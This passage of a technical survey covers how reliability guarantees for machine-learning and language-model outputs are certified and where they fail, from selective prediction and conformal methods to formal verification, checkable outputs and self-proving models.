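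The experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 150 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with 20 further attempts at each. It averaged the results over five bet sizes, from 10% to 50% of the stake. At these sizes, ten matches in a row are enough for a certificate.

The test certified 24% of the 150 problems, but averaged over all of them, the model gave the candidate answer on only about 42% of the further attempts. A second test, which combined the results for each problem into a single bet, certified nothing about AIME as a whole.

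The 36 certificates were individually correct. Each was for a problem on which the model kept giving the same answer, and the test certified none of the 101 problems on which the candidate answer came up in at most half of the further attempts. But the 36 certified problems are not evidence that the model is consistent on AIME problems in general.

More attempts at the same problem can't repair this. If results for the same problem have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating the average over all problems, n attempts at one problem are worth only

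n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. On AIME, ρ was about 0.48, so even a million attempts at one problem are worth about two attempts at different problems. If every attempt costs the same, the best plan is to try each problem once. On GSM8K, the easier set of word problems, ρ was similar, but the model gave the candidate answer about 98% of the time, so the two kinds of claim rarely conflicted.

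These certificates also concern consistency rather than correctness. On AIME, the most common answer was right for only 38% of the problems.

### A proposal for regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to require statistical bounds on the failure rates of high-risk AI systems before the systems go into use. Under their proposal, a public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions to cover. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was no higher than the authority's limit. A material update would require a new test.

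Separating the two stages is sensible, because statistics can't determine how many failures a society should accept. The proposed measurement is much less convincing. It starts with images that a network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies of each, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong category. If these scores follow a normal curve, its tail gives the probability of a failure. The method then averages this probability over the images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

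The method starts only from correctly classified images, so it doesn't count ordinary errors. A braking system that failed to recognise one pedestrian in twenty could still get an excellent score on the other nineteen. If the scores don't follow a normal curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until they do, and stating which conditions remain uncertified. The certificate would then cover only conditions in which the scores follow a normal curve, and these may not be the ones that matter on the road.

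Their example is an automatic emergency brake that may fail at most once in a billion hours, but they report no measurements for it. They write that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.3 billion billion images for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson bound would require 4.6 billion images without a failure.

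Even that would be too few, because the limit is on failures per hour, while the test measures errors per image. A camera that processes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If an error on any one of those images can cause a failure, the error rate per image must be below about three in 100 trillion.

Levy and Perl support the method with earlier experiments in which its estimates came within one percentage point of exact calculations on small networks. That is good accuracy for a failure rate of 5%, but an error of even a tenth of a percentage point is a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

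## Guarantees for the answers a system chooses to give

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and the certificate bounds the error rate among the answers it gives. A mug counter that is wrong on 10% of all photographs can't be certified for a 1% error rate on all of them, however long the test, but it may be certified for that rate on the counts it is most confident about. Selective prediction allows a few errors, unlike the learners that never err described in the section on theory, but it doesn't require the true rule to belong to a known family, as they do.

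### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a shop accepts errors in at most 2% of the counts it receives. A tester runs the counter on 1,000 photographs not used in its training. In 600 cases the confidence is at least 0.95, and three of those counts are wrong. If the tester had fixed the threshold of 0.95 in advance, the Clopper-Pearson formula from the previous section would give an upper bound of 1.3% at 95% confidence. But if the tester tried ten thresholds and kept the one that looked best, the counter had ten chances to pass by luck. Dividing the 5% risk of a false pass among the ten thresholds corrects for this and raises the bound to 1.8%. The counter still passes, with an answer rate of about 60%.

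The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because only the ranking of the answers matters. A poor ranking leaves the certificate valid but lowers the answer rate.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave the first guarantee of this kind for deep networks. Their procedure repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, so it tests only 13 thresholds with 5,000 held-out pictures. They measured confidence by the highest probability the network gave to any category. They also tried a more elaborate score, based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. The simple score did much better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the network answered 60% of the time, its error rate was 10% with the simple score and over 20% with the elaborate one.

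The table shows some of their results on separate test pictures. In the last row, an answer counts as right if the true category is among the network's top five guesses.

| Task | Limit on errors | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, top category | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, top five | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |

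Geifman and El-Yaniv claim 99.9% confidence in these limits, but their figures don't seem to support it. For the last row, the network answered about 14,800 of 25,000 held-out pictures and got 1.81% of those answers wrong. By their formula, this justifies a limit of about 2.3% at 99.9% confidence. The confidence for a 2% limit is nearer 95%, even before any correction for trying several thresholds. The error rates on the test pictures did stay below the limits, so the method worked, but with less certainty than the paper claims.

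Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, apply the same idea to language models but drop the correction for multiple thresholds. They argue that the error rate normally rises as the threshold loosens, so a tester can loosen it step by step and stop when the bound exceeds the limit. Stopping at the first failure is safe because the tester can go wrong only by passing the first threshold that is truly too loose, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the strictest thresholds let through so few answers that they fail automatically, since even 18 right answers out of 18 can't support an error limit of 15%. The tester must therefore choose a looser starting threshold in advance or skip the early failures, and skipping them brings back the extra chances to pass by luck.

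With an error limit of 15% on a test of common-sense questions, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, while an older method kept 49%. The limit was not demanding, because the model's error rate was only about 16.5% when it answered every question.

Even when the guarantee holds, a single batch of answers can exceed the error limit. Wang and colleagues counted the share of right answers kept as zero in any trial where the errors on the test questions exceeded the limit. On this measure, with the model Vicuna-13B, the Clopper-Pearson version scored 13 percentage points lower than a version with the more cautious Hoeffding bound. A more cautious bound can never let more answers through, so the Clopper-Pearson version must have exceeded the limit in at least 13% of trials. That doesn't refute the guarantee, which concerns the true error rate. When the held-out and test samples are the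 same size, chance alone would push about 12% of test samples over the limit.

Strict limits also need more labelled examples than many users have. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested 11 small open models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each certificate used 200 held-out questions. At a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 model-test pairs qualified for a certificate. While staying within that limit, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the science questions and 43.6% of the misconception questions, and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% of the science questions. No pair qualified at a limit of 10%.

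Yet Qwen2.5-14B got only 8.2% of the science questions wrong. Even for a single threshold, 16 errors in 200 questions give an upper bound of about 12% on the error rate. Certifying a model this close to the limit would take roughly 800 questions. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because the models' stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-12B was right on 89.2% of the science questions, but its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as chance. Temperature scaling can't improve the AUROC, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

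### Split conformal prediction with 99 examples

Instead of abstaining, an uncertain system can use conformal prediction to give a set of answers that probably contains the true one. With 99 held-out photographs and a target coverage of 90%, the split version of the method works like this:

1. For each held-out photograph, compute a score that is higher when the system did worse. For a mug counter, this can be the difference between its count and the true number.
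2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2.
3. For a new photograph, output every number within 2 of the count, so that "seven" becomes "five to nine".

For a system that reads digits, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the system gave the correct digit. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every digit with a probability of at least 0.15. If the system gives an image a probability of 0.80 of being a 7, 0.17 of being a 1 and 0.03 of being a 2, the set is {7, 1}.

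This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new photograph from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list of all their scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99, and the set contains the true number. Ties can only raise the coverage. For n held-out examples, the position to use is (n + 1) times the target coverage, rounded up.

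The argument needs only exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 photographs is equally likely. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that independence is unnecessary. If someone shuffles 100 photographs of the same cupboard, the photographs are related, but each is equally likely to come last. The proof also doesn't depend on the choice of score or the quality of the counter, though a bad counter gets wider sets.

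As Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conf-Gen*, the 90% is an average over the held-out examples as well as the new one. A tester with an unlucky sample gets a threshold that is too low. With 99 examples and no ties, the true coverage falls below 85% about 6% of the time. The certificates for selective prediction control this risk explicitly, but they require a stricter threshold.

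The number of examples also limits the coverage target. With 99 examples and a 99.9% target, the formula requires the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer. A 99.9% target needs at least 999 examples.

A coverage guarantee that holds on average over all sets doesn't necessarily hold for the sets that someone uses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sets miss the true count, so coverage is exactly 90%, and that 400 sets contain only one count. If all 100 misses are among those 400, a shop that orders only when the set contains a single count would base 25% of its orders on a wrong count.

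### Risk control and repeated sampling

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, extends the method to other kinds of failure. It works for any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the output becomes more cautious. For a program that lists the signs in a street photograph, the loss could be the share of signs that it leaves out. The developer chooses the least cautious setting for which

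(n × average loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where the average is over n held-out examples. The added 1 treats the next example as a complete failure. The expected loss on a new example is then no higher than the limit. With 99 examples and a limit of 10%, the total loss can be at most 9. If the loss is 1 for each set that misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, this is the same rule as taking the 90th smallest score.

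Nobody can list all the possible answers to an open question, so methods for language models sample answers one at a time until the set probably contains a right one. A 2024 method by Quach and colleagues uses several filters and calibrates each on a separate part of the data, which makes the sets larger than necessary. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues instead use a single threshold, stop sampling once the best score so far exceeds it, and then remove duplicates. On trivia questions with an older model, LLaMA-13B, both methods reached their targets, but the single-threshold method gave fewer answers at most coverage levels.

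If the model doesn't know the answer, more samples may not help. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, use held-out questions to find how many samples are needed to keep the failure rate below a limit α, and abstain if even the maximum number is not enough. A second step removes unlikely answers while keeping the risk of losing all the right ones below a limit β. Together, the two steps may fail at a rate of

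α + β − αβ

or 9.75% if both limits are 5%. On trivia questions, the actual rate for five models was between 7.7% and 8.9%. On CoQA, a set of questions about given passages, the published results use a limit of 25% for the first step, so even the strictest version allows the final set to miss every right answer 28.75% of the time.

Another solution, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues mention, is to count an abstention as meeting the target. This keeps the theorem true for every model, however bad.

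*Conf-Gen* also relaxes a condition of the original theorem, so that greater caution can sometimes make a result worse as long as it reduces the loss on average. This allows guarantees for more kinds of output, such as a chatbot that asks clarifying questions until the user's request is probably unambiguous. In another experiment, an AI agent repeats a task on the web, such as reserving a hotel room, until its attempts probably include a success. An AI judge decides what counts as success, so the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. The user also doesn't learn which attempt succeeded, and may end up with unwanted reservations.

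### Deleting doubtful claims

For a report or an email, a single text is more useful than a set of alternatives. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to give conformal guarantees for single texts. They noticed that a vague statement corresponds to a set of specific ones. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born on any farm in Kentucky, so making a statement vaguer is like adding candidates to a set.

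In their experiments, GPT-4 answered a question and split its answer into separate claims. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 write five more answers and counted how many contained it. For each held-out answer, they found the lowest threshold above which every claim was true. They sorted these thresholds and took the one at the position used in ordinary conformal prediction. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a paragraph. The guarantee is that, with the chosen probability, everything in the paragraph is true.

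Mohri and Hashimoto themselves checked the answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, because they had found extensive errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers. About 25% of GPT-4's short biographies contained no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. In the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the filter removed his date of birth but kept his newspaper and his profession. On questions from Google searches, the share of fully correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points when the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10% of the claims.

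These results come from few examples. When the researchers repeatedly split the 50 answers at random, using half to set the threshold and half to test it, the share of fully correct answers varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. They also marked somewhat generously, counting subjective claims as true.

### Guarantees met by saying almost nothing

An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If a filter leaves 60 of 100 texts empty and 10 of the other 40 contain a false claim, the filter meets a 90% target even though a quarter of the non-empty texts contain a false claim.

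In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested claim filters on biographies, maths problems and search questions, and gave the models reference material. At high factuality targets, the filters deleted most of the true claims along with the false ones, and many outputs were empty or useless. Larger scoring models didn't reliably help. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well as much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

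Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of outputs that aren't empty and, among those, the share that are fully true. They also measure whether a filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question. This last measure matters most when a later step needs one particular fact, such as the year of a battle, because filtering can remove that fact and still leave nine true sentences.

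Conformal sets have the same weakness, since coverage alone doesn't make a method informative. Barber and colleagues show this with the example of a system that counts objects in a photograph. It can achieve 90% coverage without using the photograph, by answering "any number" nine times out of ten and giving an empty set otherwise.

### Average coverage and individual inputs

Coverage of 90% overall can mean 95% on eight ninths of the photographs and 50% on the rest. If the rest show crowded shelves, a shop whose shelves are always crowded gets sets that miss the true number half the time. In a medical example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

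We would prefer conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage for each possible input. A well-known theorem rules this out unless we make assumptions about the data. If a method has 90% conditional coverage under every possible distribution, its prediction intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input that never recurs exactly. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014).

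Two photographs are almost never identical, so the held-out examples don't include the one the counter has to judge now. The theorem covers methods that don't make the natural assumption that similar photographs contain similar numbers of mugs. Without that assumption, the relation between picture and number could change abruptly at exactly this photograph, so only an unlimited range is safe.

Barber and colleagues then proved that a weaker goal is nearly as hard to achieve. Suppose we want 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the inputs, however the group is defined. One crude solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell into one such group, they would make up at most 0.5% of all inputs, and therefore at most 5% of that group. The theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than this or simple variations on it, so protecting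 all large groups at once requires sets about as wide as those needed for near-perfect overall coverage.

The problem is much easier if the tester names the groups in advance. A shop could calibrate separately on 99 photographs of crowded shelves and 99 of uncrowded ones. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues give each input the widest interval that any of its groups requires. This works well if the collection of groups is simple compared with the number of held-out examples. Assumptions about the data can help too. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that achieves approximate conditional coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

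The theorem also makes an exception for inputs that do recur exactly, such as questions about national capitals.

Selective prediction averages over inputs in the same way, so its error rate can also be much higher in one particular shop.

### Thresholds moved to other questions

Distribution shift can break these guarantees. In the example above, coverage falls from 90% to 72.5% if the share of photographs showing crowded shelves rises from one ninth to half.

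Shen measured a loss of this kind in five models. He chose thresholds on the science questions, with an error limit of 20%, and then applied them to the misconception questions. All five models exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those answers wrong. The thresholds often failed to stop wrong answers because the models' median stated confidence changed little on the harder questions, and was at least 80% for every model on both tests.

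The largest overshoots came from thresholds that had no certificate. Only the two Qwen models had certificates on the science questions, and their error rates exceeded the 20% limit by 1.3 and 10.8 points. These two overshoots are better estimates of what happens to a valid certificate, and the larger one, an error rate of 30.8%, is still a serious failure.

A threshold moved to a new setting can also be too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds from MMLU, a broad exam, rejected every answer from Qwen and Gemma models on the school science questions. The study concludes that certifying a system in a new setting requires examples from that setting.

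In other cases, error control has carried over better to a new test. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one collection of short programming tasks mostly kept errors below the limit on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports error rates broadly near the targets when the method was set on one test of long factual answers and applied to another. In both cases the two tests were of the same type, which probably helped. But a similar subject isn't always enough, because wrong answers can be harder to recognise in the new test.

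*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a program that judges whether a cited passage supports a claim. The developers calibrated it on claims paired with irrelevant passages from the same paper, and the program gave these an average probability of 20% of being supported. In real miscitations, the passage is often on the right topic but doesn't support the specific claim. The program gave unsupported claims that people had labelled an average probability of 50%, so a threshold based on the irrelevant passages accepts too many of these harder cases. Recalibrating on realistic cases restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more citations.

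Chen and colleagues found a similar drawback when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. The share of fully true texts fell well below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back up but left far more texts empty. Adding too few didn't restore the guarantee, so developers would need a good estimate of how many false claims to expect.

A system can also try to recognise unfamiliar inputs and abstain on them. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies this approach to a program that translates written instructions into formal logic. It represents each instruction as a list of numbers, measures the distance to the nearest familiar instructions, and passes the new one to a person if the distance is unusually large. A conformal argument limits how often it defers a familiar instruction unnecessarily, but there is no such limit on how many unfamiliar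 ones get through. The paper acknowledges that no procedure with a finite sample can detect every shifted input. For example, a mug counter that used this measure might classify a shelf with a reflection as familiar.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports how often two ways of setting a threshold failed in 27 tests with shifted questions. At a limit of 5%, one answered about 50% of the questions but exceeded the limit in six tests. The other never exceeded it, but answered only 1.4% of the questions. The researchers also removed the right option from some questions, so any answer would be wrong. The two versions still answered more than half of these on average, although results varied widely between runs.

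## Formal verification and checkable outputs

Statistical guarantees can fail after a distribution shift because they are based on the mix of inputs the tester sampled. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including rare ones. Researchers can prove a property of a network before it produces any answers, or check each answer as it arrives without trusting the system that produced it.

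### Proving that a label doesn't change

Most proofs about image classifiers start from one photograph. Suppose a network labels it "mug". A verification tool tries to prove that the label stays "mug" for every altered version in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than a fixed amount. There are too many versions to test one by one, so the tool calculates limits on the network's scores for all of them at once.

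As a tiny example, suppose that only one pixel may change, by an amount x between −1 and 1, and that the network computes how far "mug" is ahead of "bowl":

lead = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The label is "mug" whenever the lead is positive. Each max term lies between 0 and 1, so a crude calculation shows only that the lead is at least −0.5, which doesn't rule out a different label. The tool can then split the problem into two cases. The last term is zero when x is zero or more, and the middle term is zero when x is negative, so the lead is at least 0.5 in both cases. This proves that the label never changes.

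Real networks can contain millions of such terms, and splitting on n of them can create 2^n cases. The best tools therefore tighten the limits first, by tracking how the terms depend on the input, and split only where the result is still unclear. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample (an altered picture that gets a different label), or no answer when time runs out.

### Randomized smoothing

Another method needs less computation and works with networks of any size, but its results are not certain. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of a picture, add random noise to each, run the network on them and return the most common label. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

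Suppose the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "mug". If someone alters the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. In the worst case, all the copies with other labels lie in the direction of the shift, behind a flat boundary. A boundary that cuts off 10% of a bell curve lies 1.28σ from its centre, so the picture has to move at least that far before "mug" loses its majority. In general, the label can't change within a distance of

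R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of copies with the winning label, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the centre at which a bell curve has a share p of its area to the left. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from 0 to its maximum of 255, or 1,000 of them by 8. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a distance of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

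The method estimates p from a sample because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "mug", the Clopper-Pearson formula puts p at 99.7% or more with 95% confidence, which gives a distance of 1.37. If all of 100,000 copies get that label, the distance is still only 2.0.

Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier classified 67% of photographs correctly, and 49% were both classified correctly and certified to a distance of 0.5. With the greater noise needed to certify a distance of 3, it classified 44% correctly, and 12% were both correct and certified to that distance.

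### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading tools on the same cases under time limits. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong verdict. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The teams that proposed the cases often removed the easy ones, so these results aren't rates for ordinary pictures.

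The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 cases, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were much harder to verify. The competition's two image transformers had fewer than 80,000 weights each, while large language models have millions of times as many. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 transformer cases in which each pixel value could change by one level out of 255.

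Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but this result is somewhat suspect. The team that built this set had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so a false proof would usually go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong verdicts on other sets.

No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, although two of the three networks correctly classified more than 95% of German test signs. High accuracy on ordinary photographs evidently doesn't prevent small, carefully chosen changes to an image from changing the network's label.

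Developers can train networks so that proofs are easier to find. Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks, each tested on 10,000 pictures with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The table shows four of these networks.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel value | Right | Right and proved stable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
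| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 levels of 255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 level of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so making these networks stable against a barely visible change of eight levels greatly reduced accuracy. The wider network was slightly more accurate than the narrower one, but the tool timed out on twice as many pictures and proved fewer stable.

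### Stable labels and true labels

The main objection to treating these proofs as certificates of reliability is that they show that an answer stays the same, not that it is right. For example, a network that labels every picture "dog" is provably stable everywhere.

A proof that a model's output is stable under small changes to a picture doesn't show that the output is correct. Someone also has to confirm that the model's answer for the original picture is right and that none of the allowed changes alters what the picture shows. Test pictures come with labels to check the answer against, but a new photograph taken in a shop does not. If a model counting mugs in that photograph misses one behind a milk jug, a proof would establish only that it also misses the mug in every nearly identical photograph.

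Proving directly that a network's output is correct would require a formula for the right answer. No formula defines "a picture of a dog" in terms of pixel values, and if one did, it could largely replace the network.

Verification tools can prove much more when correct behavior can be written as a formula. One set of competition cases includes networks that predict where a database stores a record. The database determines the correct position, so a tool can prove that the prediction error stays within a limit for every input in a range. The tool α,β-CROWN proved all 194 cases in this set, which also covered two other kinds of prediction for computer systems.

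Some researchers replace the missing definition with a model of how images are formed. In the MetaRoom cases, a dense 3D scan of a room determines what a camera sees from each position. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases, but the cases cover only tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is far less than an employee moves by taking a step to the left.

Another set uses a learned generator that draws road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tools try to prove that the estimate matches the request. In 21 cases, the best tools found eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. Proofs in all 21 cases would show only that the two networks agree. If the generator draws the vehicle too close and the estimator, which was trained alongside it, still reports the requested distance, the proof succeeds even though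 the picture is wrong.

Text raises the same problem. Researchers ran verification tools on 1,080 cases in which a language model turned a sentence into 30 numbers and a small network classified those numbers, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, they generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box around the paraphrases' numbers. The tools proved that the network's label was correct throughout the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. These proofs cover only the small network, not the language model. A point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

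### Checking a matrix product

The competition organisers could check a counterexample by running the network on the altered picture. They had no similar test for a claimed proof, so they accepted it unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. The tools contain bugs, so an accepted proof may be wrong. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong verdict, on a set designed to expose false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding agent. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

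Some elementary outputs already allow such checks. The first section described one for greatest common divisors, and a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 does the same for products of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications by the school method. Checking a claimed product takes about three million. If C is the claimed product of A and B, the checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, computes

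A × (B × r)  and  C × r

and accepts C if the two results are equal.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty system gives 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), computing A(Br) gives (41, 93), while multiplying the system's answer by r gives (41, 94), which reveals the error. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the test misses the error. Two of the four possible lists of 0s and 1s reveal it.

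A single test misses an error with probability at most one half. Suppose an entry in column j of C is wrong, and every number in r except the one in position j is fixed. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results, in the row of the wrong entry, by exactly the size of the error. The gap can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them reveals the error. Twenty independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million, and together take only 60 million multiplications.

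This bound requires no assumption about the input distribution, because the only randomness comes from the checker. It holds even for a system designed to cheat, provided the system delivers C before the checker picks r.

The bound applies to the chance that a wrong product passes, which can differ from the chance that a product that passed is wrong. If only one in 1,000 of a system's products were right, up to about one in 1,000 of those that passed could be wrong.

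Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, so a shop could use this check to confirm that a remote computer ran the mug counter as intended. The check would not confirm that the count was right.

### Correcting a program with its own answers

Rerunning a system on the same input doesn't expose mistakes it makes every time. But in 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to compute some functions correctly using a program that always fails on certain inputs.

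Their simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). An example is multiplying by 7 and keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Suppose a program P is wrong on 10% of the 101 possible inputs. To find f(x), choose a random number r from 0 to 100 and compute

P(x + r) − P(r)

again keeping only remainders. Since r is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so is x + r. Each of the two answers is therefore wrong with probability at most 10%, and both are right with probability at least 80%. When both are right, the difference is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). After 25 repetitions with fresh random numbers, the most common result is wrong less than one time in 2,500. This holds for every x, including those on which P itself always fails.

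Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found a way to test such a program, P, without knowing the correct outputs. The tester checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y) for many random pairs. A program that rarely fails this test must agree with some linear function on most inputs, and a similar check tests whether that function is the intended one.

The correction works because it replaces one difficult input with two random ones. Nobody knows how to do this with a photograph. Splitting a photograph of a cupboard in half gives two mug counts that add up to the total, but the halves aren't random photographs, and a mug hidden behind a milk jug is just as hidden in its half.

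### Proof assistants

The strongest checks use a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, which is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A proof that passes is correct whoever wrote it, so a user can accept one from an AI system with a very poor record. The user must instead trust Lean's core, a comparatively small program that many people have examined.

Lean has also checked proofs about learned components, including some from *Attention at Absolute Zero*. The paper's components answer yes-or-no questions that may require following a chain of statements about people. A component learned the task in 23 training runs. The paper proves all 23 components correct within stated conditions, and Lean checked nine of the proofs.

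In five other runs, the component didn't learn the task properly, and the method rejected all five. One of these components had answered all 3,000 random test problems correctly, but the test let it run until it settled. In use, the system reads the answer sooner. The component needed two rounds of processing for each statement in a chain, so it failed on chains of four or more statements.

Formal proofs can have the same kind of mismatch, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a shop's stock never changes by more than one mug a day, and writes this as "tomorrow's stock minus today's stock is at most 1". Lean would accept a proof of this statement for a shop whose stock falls from 40 mugs to none, since 0 − 40 is also 0.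 A person still has to read the statement and every definition it uses, though that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

### Models trained to prove their answers

A correct answer is not enough for these checks, because the system must also supply the evidence. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained self-proving models, the kind mentioned in the first section, to do both. People write the fixed checking program that questions the model, and it must satisfy two conditions:

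- Completeness: for every input, some way of responding gets the right answer accepted.
- Soundness: for every input and every possible model, a wrong answer gets accepted with probability at most s.

The model's score β is the share of inputs, drawn from a given distribution, on which the program accepts its answer. Soundness means that the program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s on any input, so at least β − s of the model's answers must be right. A distribution shift may lower β, in which case the user would get more rejections, but the chance of accepting a wrong answer would still be at most s.

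In the experiment, a small transformer computed the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. Its proof was a pair of multipliers, like the −1 and 3 in the first section, and the soundness error s was zero.

| Training | Right | Right and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
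| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model proves its answers to 96% of questions, and all of these answers are correct. Another 2.6% of its answers are correct but unproved, and the checker rejects these along with the 1.4% that are wrong. The model trained only on answers is wrong on just 0.2% of questions, but a user cannot tell which ones. The last model is therefore the better choice for a system that builds on the outputs, even though it is less accurate.

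The task is only a demonstration, since an ordinary program finds greatest common divisors instantly and without errors. Each new task also needs its own checking program and, with these training methods, its own model. The underlying theory provides such checks for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but all of those problems have an exactly defined right answer. Soundness also assumes that the checker follows its procedure perfectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person reviewing a model's answer may make mistakes.

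### Certificates for the wrong question

Even a perfect checker can certify an answer to a question the user didn't ask. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, Vyas and Stoev (2026) had a language model propose designs, such as electrical filters and DNA strands, and used ordinary code to check them against equations from physics. The model produced valid designs for 44 of 50 feasible requests with the checker and 26 without it.

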